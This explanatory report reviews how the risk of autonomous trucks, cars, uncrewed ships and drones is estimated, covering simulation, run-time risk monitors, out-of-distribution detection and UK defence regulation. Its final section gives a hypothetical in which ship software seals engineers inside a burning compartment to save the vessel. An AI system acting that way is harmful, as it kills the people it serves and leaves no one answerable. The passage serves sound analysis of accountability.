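Simulation may be even more valuable for ships, since no uncrewed fleet has close to Waymo's mileage. RISE, the research institute behind much of the Swedish work on cars, ran a project with Chalmers University of Technology and the company SEAMADE. RISE's *Project Results Report* (2022) describes how they tried to give shipowners a way to judge the risk of navigation software before buying it.

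The project modelled four ships, from a 100-metre road ferry to a 183-metre chemical tanker. The team placed them in a narrow channel, a harbour approach and open water. Some scenarios had only autonomous ships, some had only ships steered by experienced navigators from a simulated bridge, and some had both. In the mixed scenarios, the navigators could sometimes talk by radio, but the autonomous ships could not announce their planned manoeuvres. The team also asked the navigators to sail with different attitudes to risk, which exposed the software to a more realistic range of human behaviour.

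The team calculated risk scores and performance indicators from the recordings. A shipowner can use these to compare software with a human navigator in the same crowded channel. Road records don't allow this comparison because no two drivers face exactly the same traffic. To convert the scores into an accident rate, such as collisions per year, the analyst would have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs on the ship's route, as importance sampling does for the child in the village.

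The simulations also cover only part of what could go wrong. At the start of the project, the researchers asked experts to name the main technical challenge of autonomous navigation. The 14 answers included emergency repairs during a voyage and the "small stuff" that an experienced crew normally fixes. The risk model covers only navigation, the subject of five of the answers. An uncrewed ship that steers perfectly could still drift onto rocks because nobody is on board to clear a blocked fuel filter.

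### Counting the situations seen only once

Both road records and simulators leave the question of how much is still missing. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate this, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. It is now called the Good–Turing estimate:

**chance that the next situation is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of situations observed**

Suppose an observer has recorded 500 situations on the village road, and imagine that one of them, chosen at random, came last. It would have been new to the observer only if no other situation on the list was of the same kind. The share of situations whose kind appears exactly once is therefore roughly the rate at which new kinds are still turning up.

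Suppose five kinds of situation appear exactly once: a funeral, a loose horse, a man carrying a door, a film crew and a tractor with a flat tyre. The estimated chance that the next situation will be of an unseen kind is 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. If the truck meets 20,000 situations a year, it would at first meet new kinds at a rate of about 200 a year. Because the estimate rests on only five kinds, it is rough, and the true chance could easily be half or double that.

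The supplier could use a few weeks of recordings to estimate the number of unlisted hours a year, instead of assuming 20. It could also freeze the list and keep observing new situations. If the next 3,000 are all of listed kinds, then by the rule of 3/n the chance of an unlisted one is at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

However, the estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the observer records the colour of every parked van, a purple one becomes a new kind and the estimate rises, even though the road is no more unusual. The estimate falls if the observer counts the man with the door as just a "pedestrian". Ideally, two situations would be of the same kind whenever the software handles them in the same way, but the developers don't fully know when it does.

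The estimate also doesn't show how dangerous a new situation is. A fleet's safe record in many situations that were new at the time would provide some evidence. If the fleet has met 3,000 of them without a fatal accident, the upper bound is one fatal accident in 1,000 new situations. If it meets 200 new situations a year, that bound still allows a fatal accident every five years.

### New places and new software

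All of these estimates assume that the future will resemble the period observed. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

Some evidence suggests that good results can carry over from one city to another. Waymo reports that its crash rates remained low after it began serving airports and expanded in Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. Over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That is encouraging for expansion to another large American city, but a British village with no pavements is less similar, and the supplier would have to argue that the differences don't matter.

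Software updates raise a similar problem. If an update introduces a fault, the miles driven before it provide no evidence about that fault. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. It says that this is normal in vehicle safety research, and that it assesses every new release against the company's own criteria before using it. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how much the service has reduced injuries so far.

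Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the earlier evidence still applies after a system or its environment changes. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the earlier table. The developer wants to make the same claim after updating the software or moving the car to another city.

| Confidence that the car is no more dangerous after the change | Further miles needed without a death |
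|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance in weeks. If the army's 100 trucks average 20 miles an hour, they would need almost five years. The supplier would probably have updated the software several times by then.

The 170 million in the last row is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met its own target. The assessor has no such direct confidence in the new version, only a belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the developer can justify confidence in the new version directly, for instance by repeating the simulations and verifying the backup system again, it should use that confidence instead.

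Staged deployment limits harm while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work in which a developer starts with a small fleet and enlarges it only as safe driving supports a longer prediction. The truck's supplier could likewise run one truck in one village for the first year. That exposes fewer people if the software is dangerous, but it also slows the collection of evidence.

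### What an average can hide

Even an accurate accident rate averages risk over everyone on the road, so Koopman and Widen's objection to judging cars by their total risk applies to it too. In one of their hypothetical cases, self-driving cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because the cars roll through stop signs. They argue that the public might reasonably reject both outcomes, the first because the children would bear a risk for other people's benefit, and the second because rolling through stop signs is plainly negligent.

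If the only alternative to faulty self-driving cars is having none, there is a serious argument for accepting them, because halving road deaths saves thousands of lives and refusing to do so also kills people, even if nobody can identify them. Usually, though, there are other options. A developer that knows its cars endanger children near school buses can fix the fault or keep the cars away from school buses, and most of the benefit remains. But the developer has to look for the pattern, and it has no reason to if it considers only the overall rate.

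Waymo's record shows no sign that its taxis have moved risk from passengers to people outside the car. Compared with what would be expected from human drivers, the taxis had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Front-to-rear collisions also fell, by 48%, but because other kinds fell further, they make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers.

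The published comparison doesn't break down injuries by age. A Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to IIHS. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. A single crash can't show whether the taxis are more or less dangerous to children than human drivers.

It would take a long record to measure the risk to children near a school. Over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have been expected to injure pedestrians in about 93 crashes. If one in 50 of those had involved a child near a school, that would be about two crashes. At least three would have to be expected for even a record with no such crashes to be informative. The army's trucks would take about 70 years to drive as far as Waymo's cars have, and the village has only one school.

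## Risk estimated while the system is running

An accident rate measured over millions of miles averages a vehicle's best conditions with its worst. The army's truck might be quite safe on a clear morning and dangerous an hour later, in rain with mud on a camera. The supplier can't predict when that will happen, but the truck's sensors can detect the rain and mud when they appear. In run-time risk estimation, software uses such readings to recalculate the risk while the vehicle is driving, so that the vehicle can slow down, stop or call for help when the estimate gets too high.

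Estimating risk during operation may also allow a vehicle to stop driving as if the worst were always about to happen. A bus programmed to treat every bystander as about to step in front of it can hardly move through a pedestrian zone. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes a project to base driving on the risk of the current situation instead of the highest risk in any situation, with an autonomous shuttle bus as one of the test platforms.

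### A bow tie with changing probabilities

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases its run-time risk estimate on a bow-tie diagram. The diagram has the hazard in the middle, threats (events that could lead to the hazard) on the left, and consequences on the right. Barriers lie along the lines connecting them. Those on the left stop threats from turning into the hazard, and those on the right stop the hazard from ending in harm.

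Their main example is a simulated car with one bow tie:

- **Threats:** a pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the car's path.
- **First barrier:** the driving software, a neural network that uses three cameras, slows the car.
- **Hazard:** the car is approaching an obstacle too fast.
- **Second barrier:** an automatic emergency brake stops the car if the radar shows an obstacle within its stopping distance.
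- **Consequence:** a collision.

Analysts have mostly used bow-tie diagrams as pictures, or asked experts for one fixed probability per barrier. Hartsell and colleagues make each barrier's chance of success depend on any faults in the car, the conditions around it and the outputs of its monitors. For the driving software, they use seven readings. Six come from the blur and blockage detectors on each camera, and the seventh measures how much the scene differs from the training images. The emergency brake's chance of success depends on how heavily it is raining and whether the radar works.

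The probabilities come from simulation. To test how well the software copes with vehicles in its path, the team ran 300 simulations in which that was the only threat. For the yes-or-no readings, they used Laplace's rule of succession:

**chance that the barrier fails = (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)**

For example, if the software fails in 5 of 98 runs with a blurred camera, the estimate is 6%. Six yes-or-no readings have 64 combinations, so 300 runs would average fewer than five per combination. The team therefore estimated the effect of each reading separately and combined them by assuming independence. This requires much less simulation, but the estimate will be wrong if, say, blur and blockage together are much worse than their separate effects imply.

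The car itself only has to look up the probabilities and multiply them. *ReSonAte*'s sequel, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), stores the probabilities in lookup tables.

### Clear weather and heavy rain

Suppose the army extends the truck's operational domain to wet roads and fits it with the same two barriers. In an average hour in the village, people step in front of it twice and it comes up behind slow or stopped vehicles four times. With invented failure rates, the calculation looks like this for two states:

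| | Clear weather, clean cameras | Heavy rain, dirty camera |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per hour | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that the software fails to slow the truck | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Approaches at unsafe speed per hour | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Chance that the emergency brake fails | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Collisions per hour | 0.00006 | 0.012 |

Rain and dirt make the first barrier 20 times as likely to fail and the second 10 times as likely, so collisions become 200 times as frequent.

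If the truck spends 2% of its hours in the second state, its average rate is about 0.0003 collisions per hour. A design-stage estimate might include only that average, which is five times too high for clear weather and 40 times too low for the rain. With a run-time estimate, the truck could stop driving for those 40 hours a year and avoid about 80% of its collisions, provided that it can find a safe place to stop.

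The benefit depends on identifying the state correctly. If there is a 10% chance that the truck is really in the second state, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.00006 + 0.1 × 0.012, or about 0.00125 collisions per hour, roughly 20 times the figure for clear weather. ReSonAte's equations allow this kind of averaging, but Hartsell and colleagues assumed that the car had exact information about its surroundings and left uncertainty about the state to future work.

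The calculation accounts for rain as a shared cause of failure because rain is part of the state, but it does not account for shared causes outside the state. Suppose a parked van hides from the radar one in ten of the obstacles that the software misses. In clear weather, the emergency brake then fails about 11% of the time instead of 1%, and the truck has 11 times as many collisions as the table shows.

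### The test in a driving simulator

Hartsell and colleagues tested their estimates in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. They used 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, and added excess brightness and blurred or partly blocked cameras. For each of 608 simulated drives, they compared the estimated collision rate with the number of collisions that occurred.

Estimated and observed collisions rose together as the weather and faults got worse. The estimates were fairly accurate below one collision a minute, but higher ones tended to be too high. The changing estimate fitted the results better than a single fixed rate for every drive by 30.9 units of log-likelihood, which makes the 608 results together about 26 trillion times more probable. This is overwhelming evidence that the estimate contained information about risk, although the improvement per drive was small,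 with each result only about 5% more probable on average.

The comparison favoured the fixed rate in one respect, because the team calculated that rate afterwards from the same collisions. But they had used a few of their generated scenes to estimate the barriers' probabilities, which may have improved the agreement.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated car crashed 0.829 times a minute, or about 50 times an hour. Engineers can easily check an estimate for such a car, but they learn little from it about a car that should kill somebody at most once in 100 million hours. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation worked because their prototype failed often. By Laplace's rule, 300 runs without a failure still give a failure chance of 1 in 302. To support the 0.001 in the truck's table, the supplier would need about 1,000 runs in that state without a failure. The team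 suggests steering future simulations towards dangerous conditions, as importance sampling does.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 2.6 metres further if it had to wait for the monitors before reacting.

The diagram gives every collision the same severity, catastrophic, so a bump at walking pace counts the same as a crash at full speed. If the truck slowed down in heavy rain, the estimate would include any drop in the number of collisions but not the reduced harm from the remaining ones. The team listed run-time estimates of severity as future work.

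They also tried the framework on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. When one thruster lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, and it fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters. At the time, they had not checked these figures against a large set of simulated runs.

### Moving between safe and dangerous states

A vehicle's software needs to choose an action that makes the situation safer, and a collision rate alone may not identify that action. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) models how a machine gets into and out of danger. Its basic unit is a risk factor, which divides the machine's possible states into safe, risky and unlabelled ones. Events called endangerments move the machine into a risky state, and mitigations move it back.

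For the truck, one factor might be "person near the path". Someone stepping off the verge is an endangerment, and slowing to walking pace is a mitigation. Ten such factors with three labels each would give 59,049 combinations. Analysts can also specify how factors depend on one another. Gleirscher gives the example of a car's airbag. If it goes off by mistake while a person is driving, it can hurt the driver and cause a loss of control. If the car is driving itself, only the injury matters.

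Risk structures are mainly qualitative, so they can show a route back to safety without giving the probability of an accident. Gleirscher intended to add probabilities later and proposed describing severity as a range, which ReSonAte lacks. *YAP* (2020) describes a tool that turns a hazard analysis into a safety controller for a robot working beside people in a factory. The tool generates parts of a probabilistic model, and a separate program checks possible controllers against that model before the engineers select one.

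How designers treat unlabelled states matters most in an open environment. They can regard a state as safe until someone identifies a danger in it, or as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. Gleirscher takes the first approach because the second can be too restrictive. The second would probably keep the truck in its depot, but the first treats any situation that nobody listed, such as the funeral, as safe.

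### Ships and drones

Few machines use risk estimates to make decisions. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay on software that adjusts itself while running, concludes that designers have largely ignored estimated risk in such decisions.

Marine engineers have gone further than most in estimating risk during operation, often using Bayesian networks like the STPA-based one for an uncrewed ship. In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) tested a real uncrewed surface vessel as it followed an underwater vehicle in Norway's Trondheimsfjord. They compared three measures of risk: expected economic loss, risk to an individual and the probability of a hazardous event. The choice of measure changed the vessel's planned path. A route that protects an expensive vehicle may not be the one that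 best protects a kayaker, so somebody has to choose the measure before the vessel can act on its risk estimate.

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) estimates severity during the voyage, which ReSonAte does not do. For each point on a possible route into harbour, a Bayesian network gives the probability of each level of harm from a collision and from running aground. The planner weights these levels to score each hazard, combines the two scores into one between 0 and 1, and rejects any stretch of route where the combined score exceeds a limit. If the scores for collision and grounding are 0.1 and 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28.

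This score is useful for comparing routes but not for checking whether the ship meets a limit on deaths per year. The weights and the acceptance limit are design choices, and the probabilities are degrees of belief rather than counted frequencies. Gezer and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. They checked that it could finish its calculations in time, but not whether its probabilities matched an accident record.

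*PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) estimates a drone's risk by using its equations of motion to work out where it could go and public maps to work out what it could hit. This approach is meant to avoid estimating how often each cause leads to an accident, because data on this are scarce. Compared with classical controllers, the paper's controllers reduced risk by up to 24% with planning before the flight and by up to 53% with control adjustments during the flight.

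*RiskFly* (2026) describes a drone that has flown both in simulation and in the real world. A neural network predicts where and when moving obstacles will come dangerously close, and the drone plans its path accordingly. It completed more flights successfully than the planners it was compared with. But its "risk" measures only closeness, with no separate estimate of harm. It also assumes that obstacles move at a constant velocity, which is wrong when, for example, a child turns back for a ball.

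### Unlisted hazards and shared sensors

A run-time estimate covers only the hazards someone has modelled. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, in which the analyst chooses the hazardous events. ReSonAte's bow tie contains a single hazard, an unsafe approach to an obstacle, so its estimate would not account for the car dragging someone after hitting her, as the Cruise taxi did.

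The monitor may also miss the same hazards as the system. If the truck's cameras fail to detect a woman carrying a sheet of plywood, a risk calculation that relies on those cameras will treat the road as clear, and the estimated risk could be lowest just before the collision.

One response is to use sensors that fail for different reasons. ReSonAte's emergency brake uses radar rather than camera images. It also doesn't need to classify what is ahead, only to detect that something is there, so changing classifications like those in the Tempe crash would not affect it.

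Separate sensors can also check whether a system is where it should be. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that finds a runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks that the aircraft is on a normal approach using its position and tilt, which could come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. This monitor still works if the camera fails, but it can't detect the failure. When the researchers added fog and blur to the pictures, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor couldn't detect the change.

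### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The other approach is out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike those the system learned from. The detector doesn't need a list of hazards, so a camel in the village street could trigger it even if nobody had thought of camels. ReSonAte feeds the output of such a detector into its estimate of how well the driving software will work, so a strange, unlisted scene can raise the estimated collision rate. The size of the increase still depends on the strange scenes in the simulations.

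In a simple version, Dario and colleagues measure the brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges in each training picture, then flag any new picture with an extreme value. Hartsell and colleagues report F1 scores of 98% for their detector of unusually bright scenes and 97% and 99% for their camera-fault detectors. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the detector finds. The scores are good, but the team had chosen all three problems in advance.

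Detectors of abnormal data perform worse when their designers don't know how the data will change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher alarm score to a random abnormal case than to a random normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When the designers had full information about the change, the detector scored 0.95 and raised the alarm after 8.2 time steps on average. Without that information, it scored 0.895 and took 12.4 steps.

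Unfamiliar inputs are also not the same as dangerous ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether monitors could identify photographs in which a widely used object detector had missed a person. They compared three out-of-distribution detectors with their own monitor, which they trained on examples of the object detector's successes and failures.

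| Monitor | AUROC on ordinary photographs | AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Three out-of-distribution detectors | 0.525–0.543 | 0.524–0.689 |
| Monitor trained on failures | 0.929 | 0.803 |

The out-of-distribution detectors did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. An object detector often misses people because they are small or partly hidden, and a child half hidden behind a van is a familiar sight. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the comparison is somewhat unfair because only their monitor had learned from failures. Still, the result gives safety engineers a strong reason not to assume that a situation is safe because it is familiar.

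The monitor helped considerably, but not enough to rely on alone. The object detector found 64.3% of the people in all the ordinary photographs and 84.5% in those the monitor accepted. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also examines the same image as the object detector, so it isn't as independent as a separate sensor would be.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose the truck meets 20,000 situations a year, of which 200 are new, and its monitor flags 90% of the new ones and 5% of the familiar ones. The truck stops 180 times for something new and 990 times for nothing unusual. It drives through the other 20 new situations without stopping. The supplier can reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the truck will then drive through more new situations.

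Some developers set the alarm threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets the threshold for robots from successful runs alone, so its guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. Even the limit on false alarms may not hold in use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear, sensor drift and changing surroundings break the assumptions behind such guarantees.

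### Can it support approval before deployment?

The Ministry of Defence requires an estimate before the truck enters service, when there are no run-time readings from the village. The supplier can still count the monitor as a safeguard, like a brake. In the rain example, if the monitor detects the dangerous state 95% of the time and the truck then stops safely, the average rate falls from about 0.0003 to about 0.00007 collisions per hour. If the monitor detects it only half the time, the rate is about 0.00018.

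To claim either figure, the supplier must estimate beforehand how often the dangerous state occurs, how often the monitor misses it and how safe it is to stop. Those estimates have the same problems as any others for an open environment, although the monitor's performance on known faults is comparatively easy to test.

Some monitors are easier to approve than others. Dario and colleagues say that engineers can verify and certify a monitor that checks fixed rules, such as whether an aircraft is within a permitted range of positions. Most detectors of unfamiliar images, however, learn their limits from data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats these detectors as only one part of run-time monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data and the model's outputs.

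Approval could depend on continued monitoring. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a machine should check whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it, by comparing its condition with a model of how its parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, for instance, the machine could rely on other sensors or notify its operator. The regulator would have to set the limits first, and the machine would not approve itself for new conditions. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification usually assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance.

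Run-time evidence can also be used to update the safety case. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of drone safety, describes dynamic safety cases, in which this evidence changes the confidence in each safety claim. If the truck's cameras were dirty for 10% of its hours instead of 2%, its average collision rate without the monitor would be about 0.00125 per hour, four times the figure in the original safety case. The supplier could discover this from the camera monitors within weeks, without waiting for a collision.

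## Uncrewed naval vessels: how UK defence assesses them now

Someone has to decide whether an uncrewed boat may go to sea, even if its supplier can't fully estimate the severity and likelihood of the accidents it could cause. A fleet of a few dozen boats would take a very long time to build up an operating record like Waymo's. UK defence therefore relies heavily on named people to accept the risk, and on limits to where and how the boat may operate.

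### Who accepts the risk

According to the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), every uncrewed vessel that the Ministry registers must have an accountable person, who has to show that the vessel meets the safety regulations. The guide comes from the Defence Maritime Regulator, the Ministry's own safety regulator for shipping. Accountable persons are Crown servants, so a supplier can estimate the risk but can't accept it.

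For high-risk military activities, the Ministry also appoints duty holders, who are personally responsible for risk to life. It developed this system after Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. DE&S (2024), the Ministry's equipment and support organisation, describes three levels of duty holder: delivery, operating and senior. They must have the authority to stop an activity if its risk is no longer both ALARP and tolerable. A duty holder who can't reduce a risk far enough refers it to the next level, and if necessary it goes to the Secretary of State for Defence. The Ministry tries to give duty holders budgets that match their responsibilities, so that they can pay for measures to reduce risk.

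The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) defines a tolerable risk as one that society is willing to live with for certain benefits, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. The duty holder therefore has to weigh benefits too, and needs more than a risk class to do so. DE&S tells its equipment teams to give duty holders enough information to operate and maintain the equipment safely. A duty holder who is told only that a collision is "class C" doesn't know whether the likelihood came from ten years of records or from a guess, or whether a new port or a software update would make it wrong.

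### What changes when the crew goes ashore

Removing the crew from a vessel protects them, but leaves nobody aboard to notice a fire, stop an oil leak or steer away from a yacht. *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment* (Barker, Groom and Hogan, 2025) describes a general expectation that risk to the crew falls while risks to third parties, the environment and the vessel's mission may rise. The accountable person then has to compare these different kinds of risk, usually using somebody else's assessment.

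Uncrewed vessels can still endanger the people who work on them. Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*, mentions that designers could fill an empty vessel with low-oxygen air to prevent fires, which would endanger a mechanic who boarded without knowing. An uncrewed boat may also be unable to rescue anyone it has knocked into the water. Under the Ministry's guide, the boat's operator must still report people in distress, and in some cases keep the boat nearby to relay messages to rescuers.

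Barker and his co-authors, consultants at Safeguard Engineering, tried to combine the different risks into one total for each vessel. They used this formula:

**total = sum over risks of (frequency × deaths^1.4)**

The exponent gives extra weight to large accidents, so one accident that kills ten people counts as much as 25 that kill one person each. Injuries count as fractions of a death. Each frequency and severity is a band on the Ministry's risk matrix for surface ships, so each total is a range.

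| Risks in the total | Crewed vessel (millionths) | Uncrewed vessel (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Four safety risks | 14 to 3,434 | 0.006 to 1.6 |
| Ten safety, environmental and operational risks | 19 to 4,790 | 25 to 6,378 |
| The same ten, allowing for links between them | 178 to 28,190 | 43 to 6,787 |

The 25 corrects an apparent misprint. The paper gives a figure 10,000 times smaller, which doesn't fit the formula or the width of the other ranges in the first two rows.

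On safety alone, the uncrewed vessel looks about 2,000 times better. With all ten risks included, it looks a third worse, although the ranges overlap almost completely. Once the analysts assume that one accident can make another more likely or more severe, it again looks better, this time by a factor of four. Applying the formula to the changes they describe would widen this last gap.

The second row depends on a table of equivalents, which counts withdrawing the vessel for repair in a naval base the same as one to ten deaths. Under the paper's categories, safety makes up 72% of the crewed vessel's highest total but less than 0.1% of the uncrewed vessel's. Because these totals combine safety with other kinds of harm, they can't be compared with a limit on deaths. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalents are subjective, and say that a total should support the detailed assessments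 without replacing them.

The example also leaves out people on other boats, who are the most likely to be hurt. It rates all four of the uncrewed vessel's safety risks "negligible", even though the vessel could hit a yacht. Adding one "improbable" collision that kills up to ten people would raise its highest safety total from 1.6 to about 2,500, not far below the crewed vessel's 3,434. The crewed vessel's total would also rise, because it could hit a yacht too, but the uncrewed vessel would no longer have a 2,000 to 1 advantage.

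The consultants recommend that the accountable person see the whole range and the assumptions behind it. These seem more useful than the totals, because someone who knows that the ranking changes with one assumption about linked accidents can ask the engineers to investigate the link.

### A collision-avoidance system, step by step

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025), presented at the same Royal Institution of Naval Architects conference, shows what evidence a supplier might gather for one part of such a vessel. Functional safety means making sure that equipment meant to prevent an accident does so. The paper's hypothetical system uses cameras and a neural network to identify objects, then chooses a course that avoids them.

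First, engineers analyse the hazards and use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, to set a target called a Safety Integrity Level, from 1 to 4. At level 2, for example, equipment in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

Second, they divide the system's work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing an output. The example concentrates on the learning stage.

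Third, they classify the system using IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on artificial intelligence in safety equipment. It is level A1 because it can act without a person's approval. It is class 2 because existing standards don't fully cover it, but engineers can fill the gap with additional methods. This class assumes that the network stops learning before it enters service and that other sensors, such as radar, provide a check. A network that kept learning at sea could fall into class 3, for which no accepted method yet reduces the risk enough. Barker and colleagues advise against relying on class 3 systems alone for anything safety-critical.

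Fourth, the engineers choose properties the system should have and decide how to check them. The worked example covers "specifiability", which here means specifying the training data the network needs to recognise different objects in different weather and seas. The organisation that builds and runs the system must meet separate requirements.

| Kind of measure | Subject | What the assessor looks for |
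|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Amount of data | Adequate coverage |
| Quantitative | Type of data | Suitable objects, weather, regions and backgrounds |
| Quantitative | Labels | Written guidelines and independent checks of random samples |
| Quantitative | People labelling | A stated minimum number, working independently |
| Qualitative | Management | Oversight of risk, ethics and learning during operation |
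| Qualitative | Governance | Clear structures for making decisions |
| Qualitative | Impact assessment | Attention to bias, inconsistent behaviour and unsafe failures |
| Qualitative | Trustworthiness | Evidence that the system is reliable and explainable |
| Qualitative | Feedback | Monitoring and incident reports after deployment |

The first four measures involve things that could be counted, but the paper gives no minimum number of pictures or labellers, and none of the measures produces a probability of collision. A thorough check of the labels makes a dangerous detector less likely, but nobody can convert it into failures per hour. One vessel would need to spend about 3 million hours, or 342 years, at sea without a dangerous failure to demonstrate level 2 by observation alone. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the evidence of good engineering supports the claim that the numerical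 target has been met.

That evidence is still useful. Barker and colleagues intend it as one part of a safety case and argue that it complements STPA, which can identify an unsafe command but often doesn't lead to a requirement engineers can check.

### At least as good as a crew

The Defence Maritime Regulator places each vessel in a high, medium or low risk category. It considers physical features such as length, speed and weight, as well as the vessel's cargo, how it will be used, how near it will come to other people and how autonomous it is. The further the vessel goes from its operator and the less the operator controls it, the more evidence the regulator expects. The category reflects how much harm the vessel could do and how much scrutiny it needs, and an assessor can assign it without knowing how often the vessel will collide with something.

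Where an uncrewed vessel can't follow a rule written for crews, the Ministry of Defence requires it to meet the rule's intent to a standard "at least as good as" that expected of a conventional crewed vessel. For instance, a rule about keeping a lookout might become a requirement for cameras and radar that detect other boats as early as a sailor would.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military aircraft, has a similar test. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers software that learns from data, which may present risks that are "difficult to quantify". Where such software replaces a person or an older program, the developer must check whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent".

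Showing that software is equivalent to a crew can avoid one of the hardest estimates, which is how often each situation occurs. If the software performs at least as well as a crew in every situation, and the consequences are no worse, its total risk is no higher. But if it performs better in fog and worse among kayaks, the analyst needs to know how common fog and kayaks are. As with the truck, the analyst also needs to know how well a crew performs in the same situations.

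Assessors could also miss a dangerous weakness if they take "globally" to mean overall performance. Suppose a lookout and a camera system each encounter 1,000 boats, of which 50 are kayaks. The lookout misses ten boats, including two kayaks. The camera system misses eight, all of them kayaks. It misses fewer boats overall, but it misses 16% of the kayaks, compared with the lookout's 4%. Assessors should therefore ask for results by type of boat.

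The Military Aviation Authority does not expect tests to establish that a system is safe, since testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible. It recommends that early systems use networks that stay fixed after training, with conventionally built monitors to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The safety case should include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of risk, so that the duty holder can judge how much to trust it, although the notice sets no limit on acceptable uncertainty.

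### Can duty holders answer for a weapon that decides for itself?

Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, studied whether the duty-holder system suits weapons that choose their own targets. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a handgun. Engineers certify that the gun is "safe to operate", and instructors certify that the soldier can "operate safely". If software inside the gun decides when to fire, neither certificate covers that decision.

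For *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues compared how fields such as space, medicine and cars assure safety, and interviewed 20 people from the Ministry and industry. They report that most interviewees confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones. All the interviewees agreed that operators should be able to turn the level of autonomy up or down. Some developers of ships and cars had assumed that nobody would need manual controls, and later had to add them or abandon their trials.

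The researchers concluded that the existing system struggles with autonomy because it divides the work between organisations that certify equipment and organisations that train sailors. The certifiers can't use their normal software checks on a neural network's decisions, and the trainers aren't equipped to examine its training data. The researchers propose adding a third judgement, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", while keeping the other two, because the boat still has an engine to inspect and maintenance staff to train.

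A hypothetical example shows why a duty holder might hesitate to accept such a risk. A ship's software detects a fire, calculates that the engineers in the compartment cannot put it out or escape in time, and seals them in to save the ship. The engineers die even though nothing has malfunctioned, and someone would still have to answer for their deaths in court.

Under the proposal, a project team would first ask whether the system needs autonomy at all, and whether autonomy is worth the cost. A system that passed would receive interim accreditation for a particular environment, and full accreditation only after long and consistently safe use. The Ministry could withdraw either. Spayne and colleagues think some systems will never qualify, and that buying autonomous systems as a general rule is not currently viable. They would mostly reserve autonomy for emergencies, such as when an operator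 is incapacitated.

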